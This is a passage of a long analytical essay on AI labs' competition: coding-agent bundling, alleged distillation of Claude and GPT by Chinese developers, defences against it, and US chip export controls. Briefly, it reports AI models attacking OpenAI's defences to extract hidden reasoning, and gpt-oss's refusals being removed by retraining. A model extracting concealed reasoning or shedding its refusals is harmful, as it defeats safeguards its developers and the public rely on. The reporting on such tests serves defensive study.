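Smaller companies can offer a choice of models without training any. Zed's editor works with Claude Code, Codex, DeepSeek and models on the user's own machine. It connects to agents through an open protocol called ACP, so programmers can change agents without changing editors, which Zed presents as a reason to choose its product. OpenCode offers a similar choice. The number of people who bookmarked it on GitHub, where programmers share code, grew from 39,800 to 71,900 in one month, according to Garry's List, though this doesn't show how many people used it.

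If such tools become as good as Claude Code, the web developer in the example will no longer pay the $30 for a better tool, and the lab will be back to charging only for its model's lead.

### Customers who are also competitors

A lab that sells its own coding agent can undercut customers that sell similar ones. Forbes reported that Cursor's internal analysis found a $200 Claude Code plan could consume about $2,000 of computing in 2025. Another source later put the figure at $5,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute*. Alderson thinks these figures reflect API prices rather than Anthropic's own costs. If so, serving such a user costs Anthropic about $500, while Cursor would have to pay Anthropic close to $5,000 for the same tokens. Cursor then couldn't match the $200 plan without using a cheaper model.

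Toolmakers also risk losing access to a lab's models. In 2025, Anthropic left the coding tool Windsurf out of the launch of Claude 4, then withdrew nearly all of Windsurf's access to older Claude models with less than five days' notice, according to Acidbath. Any toolmaker that depends on Claude now has a reason to keep an open-weight model ready. The programmer George Hotz made a similar point about the January block, warning Anthropic that "you will convert people to other model providers".

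Other critics called the block anti-competitive. David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, described it as a "paranoid attempt to force devs into Claude Code". US antitrust law can forbid tying, in which a seller with market power in one product makes customers take a second product to get the first. A straightforward tying claim against Anthropic would be difficult, because anyone can buy Claude through the API and use it in OpenCode. A complaint would have a better chance if it focused on price, because customers may have little choice when the bundle costs $200 and the same tokens alone cost thousands of dollars.

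Economists of the Chicago school argued that companies usually bundle for efficiency rather than to shut out competitors. Anthropic could say that controlling the harness helps it control costs. De Cornière describes an exception in which a supplier profits from anti-competitive bundling by selling to competing companies under secret contracts. Individual Claude plans don't fit that description, though a lab's private deals with rival software companies might. In either case, a plaintiff would probably have to show that Anthropic has market power, which is harder while customers can switch to Codex or build on Kimi as Cursor did.

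## Stopping rivals from training on a model's answers

Every customer of a closed lab, whether by subscription or through the API, receives text that could help train another model. OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese developers of secretly collecting this text on a large scale. If they are right, each new flagship model speeds up development of the open-weight model that will later undercut it.

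### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, called the student, on answers from another, called the teacher. The developer first writes prompts that exercise the skill it wants the student to learn, such as fixing bugs in large programs. It sends them to the teacher, saves the answers and discards the bad ones. It can check code by running it, and might ask a second model to grade essays. It then trains the student, which is usually already a capable general model, on the remaining answers.

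For a prompt *x* and an answer made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *yₙ*, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*yₙ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₙ*₋₁)]

Here *p* is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote next. The total is zero if the student gives every one of the teacher's tokens a probability of 1, and it rises as those probabilities fall. Models learn from web pages in the same way, but a web page is rarely a complete worked solution to the exact problem a developer cares about.

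Labs routinely train one of their own models on another's answers, as Meta did when it made Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark. Training on a competitor's answers saves a great deal of research. Suppose a lab's model at first solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts. The lab has to run and check about 1,000 attempts to get one good solution to train on. By the time the lab sells the finished model, it solves half of these problems, so a competitor needs about two attempts for each solution. The competitor also avoids paying for the training methods that the lab tried and abandoned.

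A model's answers are cheap to buy. At the list price of Claude Fable 5.2, a million exchanges with 500 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens each would cost $204,000. Thirteen million would cost about $2.7 million, a tiny fraction of what OpenAI spent on research and development before GPT-5. They would cost only about $66,000 through subscriptions if a $200 Claude plan provides $8,000 of use a month, as SemiAnalysis measured in June. Long coding tasks use many more tokens, and a rival still needs the chips to train a large model on the answers.

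Imitation alone is unlikely to put a student model ahead of its teacher. The teacher can't demonstrate skills it doesn't have, and nobody can collect its answers before it goes on sale. A distiller can do somewhat better by combining several teachers with different strengths. It can also have the teacher write problems or grade the student's attempts for reinforcement learning. This could in principle take the student past its teacher, but the distiller would then be paying for a good deal of research itself.

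Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, worries that China could stay six to twelve months behind the United States while spending 5 to 10% as much, then use the savings to overtake it once the American market falters. He described this strategy in an interview for Johnson (2026), *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

### The accusations of February 2026

OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives' Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work and of using new methods to avoid detection, according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from, The News reported. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the models' outputs automatically.

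Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave much more detail. It described three campaigns with more than 16 million exchanges in total.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
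| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agent skills, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding with agents, use of tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts across the three campaigns, and said that Moonshot AI had used hundreds of them. The accounts averaged roughly 690 exchanges each, which is unremarkable when a coding agent can make thousands of requests in a day. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers went through proxy services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, replacements appeared within hours, according to Just Security.

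MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges, while DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1%. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected almost half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which would be unusual for an ordinary customer.

The attributions are plausible, and Anthropic says other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. But outsiders can't check the attributions without the account records, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reported a similar complaint from Google that month, about a single campaign that sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests.

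DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's letter. The Chinese government gave the fullest reply to the American accusations months later, after the White House had backed the labs.

### Washington's response and Kimi K3

The first bill on the subject, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, dates from 15 April 2026, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation, AP (2026) reported. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, Kratsios conceded that the resulting models do not match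 the originals' full capabilities, but they sell for less.

The memo promised to share intelligence with American labs, work with them on good defensive practice and "explore" ways to hold the distillers accountable. The bill goes further. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the government would have 180 days to identify the companies responsible and their account suppliers, and would publish a list of attackers. A committee led by the Commerce Department would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, the register of foreign organisations that require a licence to trade with. The president could also freeze their property but would not have to, which leaves room to bargain with companies that agree to stop.

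Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Six days later, Kratsios accused the company of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3 (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for companies whose distillation amounted to theft. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was more cautious that week, saying it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

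China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation about K3 and said that distillation is widespread in both countries. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* describes this as the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusation.

In September, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a formal warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It said that Moonshot AI had extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3, and had used GPT-4o in the same way for its earlier K2. The agencies also named DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government probably knew. The ministry replied on 9 September that the accusations had no factual or legal basis, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale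 AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot AI on 30 September. Its report, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, describes an operation, first seen in early July, to extract the reasoning that OpenAI hides from customers. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI linked a core group of the accounts involved to people associated with Moonshot AI but offered no hard evidence for the link. The campaign began at most about two weeks before K3's launch, so it can have contributed very little to that model, but it could have contributed more to K3.1 Pro.

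None of this had produced a new law by mid-November. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was then still urging Congress to pass the April bill and the government to put the labs involved on the Entity List. In October, Harrigan and a Democratic colleague, George Whitesides, introduced a milder bill under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres, but it applies whether or not a company has distilled anything.

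### Defences and who pays for them

A reasoning model's written working is the most useful part of its output to copy, because a model trained on it can learn each step. OpenAI shows its customers a summary of that working instead. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published on 20 November 2026, includes a controlled test of how much this hinders copying. OpenAI trained some copies of a student model on a stronger model's exact reasoning, and others on the summaries and final answers that customers see. The copies trained on the exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese account of the experiment.

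Hiding the reasoning works only if customers can't trick the model into revealing it. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI had six AI models attack its defences. In one test, the success rate at extracting reasoning from earlier in a conversation fell from 54% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. At the lower rate, a million attempts would produce 2,000 pieces of reasoning instead of 540,000, and that many attempts are also hard to conceal. But OpenAI designed both the attacks and the defence, and a distiller may find a method that the six models did not try.

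Hiding a model's reasoning also harms honest customers. O'Shei objects that they are billed for the reasoning and need to see it, since it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. Hiding it also makes it harder for researchers to study how models reason. They can read all of gpt-oss's reasoning, as OpenAI intended, but gpt-oss is far weaker than the models people now worry about.

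Labs also check who their customers are. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because distillers most often used these routes to set up false accounts. Students and independent researchers use the same routes to get access. Stricter checks are probably harder on people without an institution to vouch for them than on well-funded distillers, who can buy access through a reseller.

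Automated systems look for unusual use. A request for careful data analysis is harmless by itself, but Anthropic becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. 新智元 reported that OpenAI bans whole networks of linked accounts, between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week. The bans increased sharply in the summer of 2026. Such large numbers may mean that detection has improved, or that distillers can easily replace banned accounts. They don't show how many honest customers a lab banned by mistake.

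Some warning signs also fit honest customers. The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise labs to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for subscribers who use far more than they pay for. Many enthusiastic users of Claude Code do both. An outside group that tests a model's safety may also send thousands of nearly identical prompts to measure how often the model fails.

The three agencies also recommend that labs subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. This could be more effective than a ban, because the distiller doesn't know to open a new account. It would also be worse for anyone the lab wrongly suspects. A researcher can appeal a ban, but may publish false results after receiving altered answers. Anthropic says it is developing countermeasures that won't affect legitimate customers, but these would depend on telling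 those customers apart from distillers.

Distillers spread their requests across several companies, so labs could identify them more reliably by comparing records. Anthropic already shares technical warning signs with other labs and cloud companies. Because the labs are competitors, antitrust law makes them wary of sharing more. Just Security argues that courts would probably allow narrow exchanges about false accounts and methods of attack, but that company lawyers will hold back until the government confirms they are legal. It calls for the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue guidance like their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, followed by legal protection from Congress.

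A defence against distillation can pay for itself just by delaying a rival. In the worked example with the $3 billion model, an extra half-month of lead was worth $200 million, enough for the lab to break even instead of making a loss. That is a good return on some classifiers and a larger enforcement team, as long as they do delay the rival.

### How much of the small lag comes from distillation

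The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Scale and sophistication are weak evidence for this, because a company can put great effort into collecting data that improves its model only slightly. Just Security, which favours sanctions, acknowledged after the April measures that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular lab.

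The agencies' lists raise doubts about the details. The agencies write that DeepSeek used a dozen American models for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the dozen include Claude 3.7, which came out a month after R1, and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Data from these later models may have gone into the updated versions of R1 that DeepSeek released, but it cannot have gone into the original R1, which set off the price competition of January 2025. In testimony to a House committee, Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, also attributed R1 to distillation and noted that DeepSeek's own paper describes using external data, a phrase that could cover many sources.

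The dates also leave little time for Moonshot AI to have trained K3 on Fable 5's answers, which is the most prominent accusation. K3 launched 37 days after Fable 5 went on sale. In that time, Moonshot AI would have had to collect the answers, filter them, finish training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and test it. Fable 5's answers could have improved the last stage of training, which often has a large effect on how well a model codes or uses tools, but they can't explain most of K3's development. The timing objection doesn't apply to the several older Claude and GPT models that the agencies also accuse Moonshot AI of using.

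Open-weight models were already close to the frontier before the period covered by the accusations, which the agencies date from "at least late 2024". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was less than three months behind when it came out in July 2024, by either Raschka's count or Epoch AI's. A company with enough chips and researchers could evidently stay within a few months of the frontier that year. It is harder to say whether Chinese developers, with fewer chips, could have done so in 2026 without training on their competitors' answers.

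In Epoch AI's comparison of benchmarks, which wasn't a study of distillation, open-weight models trailed closed ones by nearly twice as long on private questions as on public ones. One would expect that gap if a developer had trained its model on a competitor's answers to the kinds of question it thought to ask, but also if it had trained on tasks resembling the public tests and never used a competitor's model. The gap therefore isn't enough to distinguish between them.

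OpenAI's experiment is better evidence that copying works, because the student models differed only in what they were trained on. It shows that, for some security work, exact reasoning is more useful to train on than a summary. It doesn't measure how many months a Chinese developer saves, and most of the exchanges Anthropic counted were about coding and tools.

The most direct evidence so far is Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November 2026. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that improved defences against distillation were part of the reason, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If so, Z.ai had been relying on American models enough for reduced access to contribute to the delay. However, this is one anonymous source, and Z.ai did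 not immediately respond to questions. Z.ai also released a smaller model that month, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models three or four times the size.

If GLM-5.5 is delayed further, it will be hard to tell whether the cause is the labs' improved defences against distillation or the new chip rule. A long delay after the labs improved their defences would have suggested that distillation had mattered a lot, but the chip rule took effect in the same month, and the same person expected it to push the launch into 2027.

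Distillation probably shortens the lag, especially for coding agents, where the campaigns were largest. Public evidence doesn't show whether it saves two weeks or several months. Measuring the difference would require training the same large model with and without a competitor's answers, and the companies best placed to do that have strong reasons not to publish the results.

### Whether it is theft

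In February, Anthropic complained that the three developers had broken its terms of service and its ban on use in China. Terms of service are a contract, and a company that breaks a contract may owe damages but has not necessarily stolen anything. Suing is also difficult when a developer in Beijing gets access through a reseller's false account.

Copyright offers the labs little help. American law protects works by human authors, so an answer a model wrote on its own usually has no copyright to infringe. The White House memo treated existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets as inadequate for large-scale distillation, according to Sun Media's *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the House bill. A trade secret claim is weaker for answers, which labs sell to millions of people, than for hidden reasoning, so labs have a legal reason as well as a technical one to keep that reasoning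 hidden.

False identities are the easiest part to condemn, because a company that opens thousands of accounts under invented names to get around a ban is deceiving the seller, whatever it does with the answers. Lichtenberg (2026) described the dispute as being over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Much of the disagreement is about how far the fraud makes the later training wrong too.

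Critics point out that the labs trained on other people's work without asking. Media organisations and artists are suing American AI companies over this, as Johnson noted in the report on Harrigan's bill. The comparison weakens the labs' moral claim. If a model may learn from a newspaper's articles without permission because learning is different from copying, it is hard to see why another model shouldn't learn from Claude's answers. A lab can reply that its customers accepted a contract and most newspaper readers did not, but that supports a claim for breach of contract, which is much less serious than the theft Kratsios and Bessent alleged.

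OpenAI and Anthropic also argue that distillation is dangerous, since a model trained on another model's answers can learn its abilities without its refusals. This is a reasonable concern, but it applies to strong open-weight models whether or not they were distilled. OpenAI's researchers, for example, removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals with some extra training. Preventing distillation could therefore delay dangerous open models without making them safer.

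A law against theft by distillation would have to allow ordinary distillation. In July, Kratsios tried to separate the two, calling legitimate distillation "vital" and objecting only to the large-scale, covert kind. Size alone is a poor test, because Anthropic counted 150,000 exchanges in DeepSeek's whole campaign, and a large company could send Claude that many routine requests in a day. Sun Media reported criticism that the House bill relies too heavily on violations of terms of service, which differ between companies and change often. Under such a rule, a private company could alter the grounds for federal sanctions by changing its terms. The critics would instead require deliberate account fraud together with systematic extraction, a public summary of the evidence for each accusation, and explicit protection for open-source development and safety research.

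The September warning from NSA, CISA and FBI does not clearly separate prohibited distillation from other uses of AI models. The agencies list gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot AI's sources, although OpenAI published that model under a licence that lets anyone use it for almost any purpose. They also list MiniMax's use of Claude Code for its own programming, which may well break Anthropic's rules but is not distillation. Harrigan's bill would require NIST to settle such questions, starting with the definition of a distillation attack.

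Penalties meant for the Chinese developers could also affect American companies. Just Security warns that Entity List designations would burden cloud companies with checks on their customers, and that freezing a developer's property could disrupt hosting, payments and licences. A freeze would also raise hard questions for companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, such as Cursor, which built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5.

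## Lobbying for chip export controls

A developer that has collected millions of Claude's answers still needs chips to train a model on them. The best AI chips come from American companies, mainly Nvidia, so the US government can decide who may buy them. Anthropic has argued since at least January 2025 that China should not be able to buy them. Its stated reason is national security, but fewer chips for Moonshot AI or DeepSeek would also extend Claude's lead.

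### What a shortage of chips limits

Training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks. A lab with fewer chips has to train a smaller model, use less data or take longer. Labs also need chips to run experiments before training, many of which produce nothing useful, and to answer every customer request.

A lab that publishes its weights no longer has to serve every user of its model itself. Hosts outside China, such as Fireworks, can buy chips that Moonshot AI can't, and run Kimi K3 on them. A Chinese lab that kept its model closed would have to turn customers away when its own chips were busy. Chip controls therefore give Chinese developers one more reason to publish their weights. This is a drawback for American labs, which have to compete with those models on price.

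In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can reduce these risks only at the right chokepoints. Chips are a natural candidate because developers need them for training and experiments, so a shortage takes effect before there are any weights to copy.

DeepSeek charges more during business hours in Beijing, which encourages customers to move work to quieter hours. This suggests that the company is short of chips for serving customers, but the evidence is weak because a company with plenty of chips might also charge more at peak times if its daytime demand were high enough.

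### Amodei's case for controls

Many people took DeepSeek's R1 as proof that export controls had failed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied within days in an essay on his website, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. His argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve steadily as labs spend more on training them. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

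Better methods reduce the cost of reaching a given level of performance, and Amodei guessed that this cost fell by a factor of about four a year. If solving 40% of the tasks costs $10 million, a method that halves the cost lets a lab do it for $5 million. But a lab that can afford $10 million will still spend the full amount, because a better model is worth so much more. On this view, DeepSeek's efficiency made chips more valuable, since each one produced more.

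Amodei also thought DeepSeek's achievement was roughly in line with the trend. He described its V3 model, on which R1 was built, as close to American models that were seven to ten months older. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, worth about $1 billion, and he estimated that the major American labs had only two or three times as many. If so, R1 is evidence of what a talented company could do with a moderate supply of chips, but little evidence of what it could do with very few.

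He expected AI that is smarter than almost all people at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. He reasoned that smugglers might hide a trade worth $1 billion but would struggle to hide one worth $10 billion. If controls kept China from getting millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time, and they might use it to build still better AI and extend their lead. If China got the chips, it could put more of its talent and money into military uses.

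His claim had become more modest by July 2026. In a statement published by Anthropic, he wrote that without American chips China "cannot build more powerful models than the US", but that distillation could bring it within a few months of the US. A lead of a few months is a much weaker result than being the only country with the technology. Whether that lead is enough depends on how much a country could do with the best AI before its rival caught up, which the scaling argument doesn't show.

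### The rules on Nvidia's chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first chip export controls in October 2022. They barred sales to China of Nvidia's H100, then its best chip, but allowed the H800, a version for the Chinese market. A year later the Bureau tightened the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which barred sales of the H800 to China as well.

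Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit within the new limits. Amodei wanted the government to ban it too. He acknowledged that it was less efficient for training but pointed out that it was more efficient for sampling, or producing answers. That matters for reinforcement learning, which requires a great many answers. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The halt matched Amodei's request, but that doesn't show that he influenced it.

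The outgoing Biden administration tried to require licenses for chip sales worldwide. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would also have controlled the weights of some advanced closed models. The new administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. At the same time, it warned companies that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could break American law (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*).

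In January 2026 the government made it easier to get a licence to export the H200, a stronger Hopper chip. The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, exporters had to certify that the United States had enough supply, have the chips tested there and check their customers. The chips also passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

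Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to approve the sales faster. The Chinese government was also holding up the sales. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent import some chips, but each company had to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

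Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in its third quarter and then stopped, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported on 18 November.

### Rented chips

For years, Chinese companies could use chips they were not allowed to buy by renting them from data centres abroad. Since November 2023, American rules had required a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, and the Bureau repeated this in guidance on 31 May 2026, according to Quartz (2026). But if a Singaporean company owned the chips and a Chinese lab used them remotely from Beijing, no chips had been exported to the lab. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, told Congress that this gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*).

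The Bureau closed much of this gap in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide a "significant volume" of computing to a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already did so have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face restrictions on future chips. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

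The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. American companies' own data centres in those countries are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports.

The restriction depends on who receives the computing power, so it doesn't seem to affect a host that runs a Chinese model for other customers. If Fireworks serves Moonshot AI's K3 to a software company in Ohio, the customer is American. The rule can make it harder for Moonshot to train its next model, but it doesn't make K3 harder to buy.

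### Anthropic's dispute with Nvidia

The Bureau can reverse its own rules, as the H20 and H200 decisions showed. Anthropic has therefore supported three bills that would make the controls harder to relax or evade. The AI OVERWATCH Act would have Congress review proposed licences to sell sensitive chips to adversary countries. The Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

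Most of the technology industry's main lobby groups opposed the bills or stayed out of the debate. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, asked Congress to remove all three from the annual defence bill, warning that they would weaken American companies in world markets. Anthropic left ITI over this request in September 2026 (Curi, 2026, *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*).

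OpenAI, Google and Nvidia are all members of ITI. An ITI spokesperson said there was "broad consensus" among members against adding the bills to the defence bill, which nominally puts OpenAI on the opposite side from Anthropic. This is weak evidence of what OpenAI wants, because a company may tolerate some of its trade association's positions, or oppose these bills while supporting the existing controls. Still, OpenAI would gain about as much as Anthropic if Moonshot AI progressed more slowly, and it did not publicly break with ITI over the bills. Commercial interest in a longer lead therefore can't fully explain what Anthropic did.

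Nvidia's interest is easier to identify, since it makes money on every chip it sells. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia and its competitor AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the provisions. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and until November its chief executive, argued that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises his reasoning that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market, while licensed sales preserve American influence.

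The argument for selling chips to China is serious, but it depends on China wanting them. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that China had refused most H200 deliveries before Nvidia stopped selling them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, attributes this to a preference for building demand for Chinese chips. If he is right, the United States could not have kept China dependent on Nvidia through licences alone.

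Anthropic's side was winning by December. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 8 December that the House's defence bill contained all three measures and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The Republican senator Jim Banks took credit for including the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (WBIW, 2026). The bills also had backing from both parties and from conservative groups such as Heritage Action, so they might have got this far without Anthropic.

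### How much lead a chip shortage should produce

Amodei's figures make it possible to estimate how far behind a lab with fewer chips should be. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of capability falls fourfold each year, and a follower benefits from the same improvements as the leader. If the leader can train with *k* times as much computing, the follower has to wait until the requirement has fallen by a factor of *k*:

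delay in months = 12 × log₄ *k*

| Follower's computing, as a share of the leader's | Delay |
|---|---|
| 63% | 4 months |
| 50% | 6 months |
| 25% | 12 months |
| 7% | 23 months |

Each time controls halve a rival's computing, in other words, the lead should grow by half a year.

The last row matters because Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. A Chinese lab that trained only at Horinger should trail a lab using all of the largest site by almost two years. If efficiency improved tenfold a year instead of fourfold, the delay would still be about 14 months.

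Open-weight models have trailed by about four months on Epoch AI's general index, which under the formula corresponds to a follower with 63% of the leader's computing power. Their lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks corresponds to between 32% and 40%. So either Chinese developers have much more computing power than Horinger suggests, or they need less of it than the formula implies.

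Both are probably true. A single site is a poor measure of the computing power a company can use, and American labs need many of their chips to serve paying customers. Distillation and published research also let a follower skip some of the experiments that the leader had to run. The 7% figure is good evidence that China is short of domestically produced computing power, but it can't be converted directly into a lead in months.

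### Leaks in the controls

Chinese labs seem to have used far more American computing power than the controls were meant to allow. According to Technopolis News, every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, thinks the labs may have trained the models in data centres outside China.

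The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and the Justice Department has opened a criminal investigation. Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to the company's former head. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made deals worth $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

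Amodei thought that even a $10 billion trade would be hard to hide. The Megaspeed deals were larger than that, but much of the business may have involved renting, which was legal and so didn't need to be hidden. His essay covered smuggling and chips that the rules still permitted, but not rental.

Rented chips were probably a bigger source of computing than the licensed sales that Anthropic and Nvidia argued about. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue over the following year. Nvidia made $2.4 billion in China in one quarter, which would be $9.6 billion a year at the same rate. The difference is large, though the comparison is rough because the forecast may also include sales to Southeast Asian and Brazilian customers with no link to China.

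China is also replacing some American chips with its own. In December 2026, DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, a small model. Training a model the size of K3 is considerably harder than serving a small one, because it needs thousands of chips working together without frequent failures.

### Why nobody can observe the lag without controls

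Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that three years of tightening controls did not open a lasting gap and that the gap narrowed. Researchers disagree about whether it narrowed, because it has shrunk by some measures and grown since early 2025 by others. But China has remained only months behind, so any prediction that the controls would leave it years behind was wrong.

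The controls may still have had an effect. Without them, K3 might have matched Claude Fable 5 on the day of its release, or Moonshot AI might have been ahead. Measuring the effect would require knowing how far Chinese models trailed before the controls began, but Epoch AI's series starts in January 2023, three months after the first controls. ChatGPT itself came out only in November 2022.

Comparing developers doesn't solve the problem either. Amazon can buy as many chips as it can afford, yet its open-weight model, Ergo, is further behind the closed models than Moonshot AI's K3.1 Pro is, so chips are evidently not enough. Moonshot AI might be better at training models, in which case it would do even better with Amazon's chip supply.

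The H200 decision loosened the controls, but it isn't a useful test of their effect because China refused most deliveries. The November rule should be more informative, but data centres have until February to comply, and even after that a lab may still be using models it trained earlier on rented chips. Closed labs have also improved their defences against distillation, so it is hard to attribute a delay like that of GLM-5.5 to the rule alone.

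Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reaches a more cautious conclusion, which fits this evidence better. It argues that controls cost China money and slow it down but can no longer determine who leads in AI. The scaling argument gives good reason to think that controls cause some delay, but nobody has measured how much.

### What controls cost and whom they benefit

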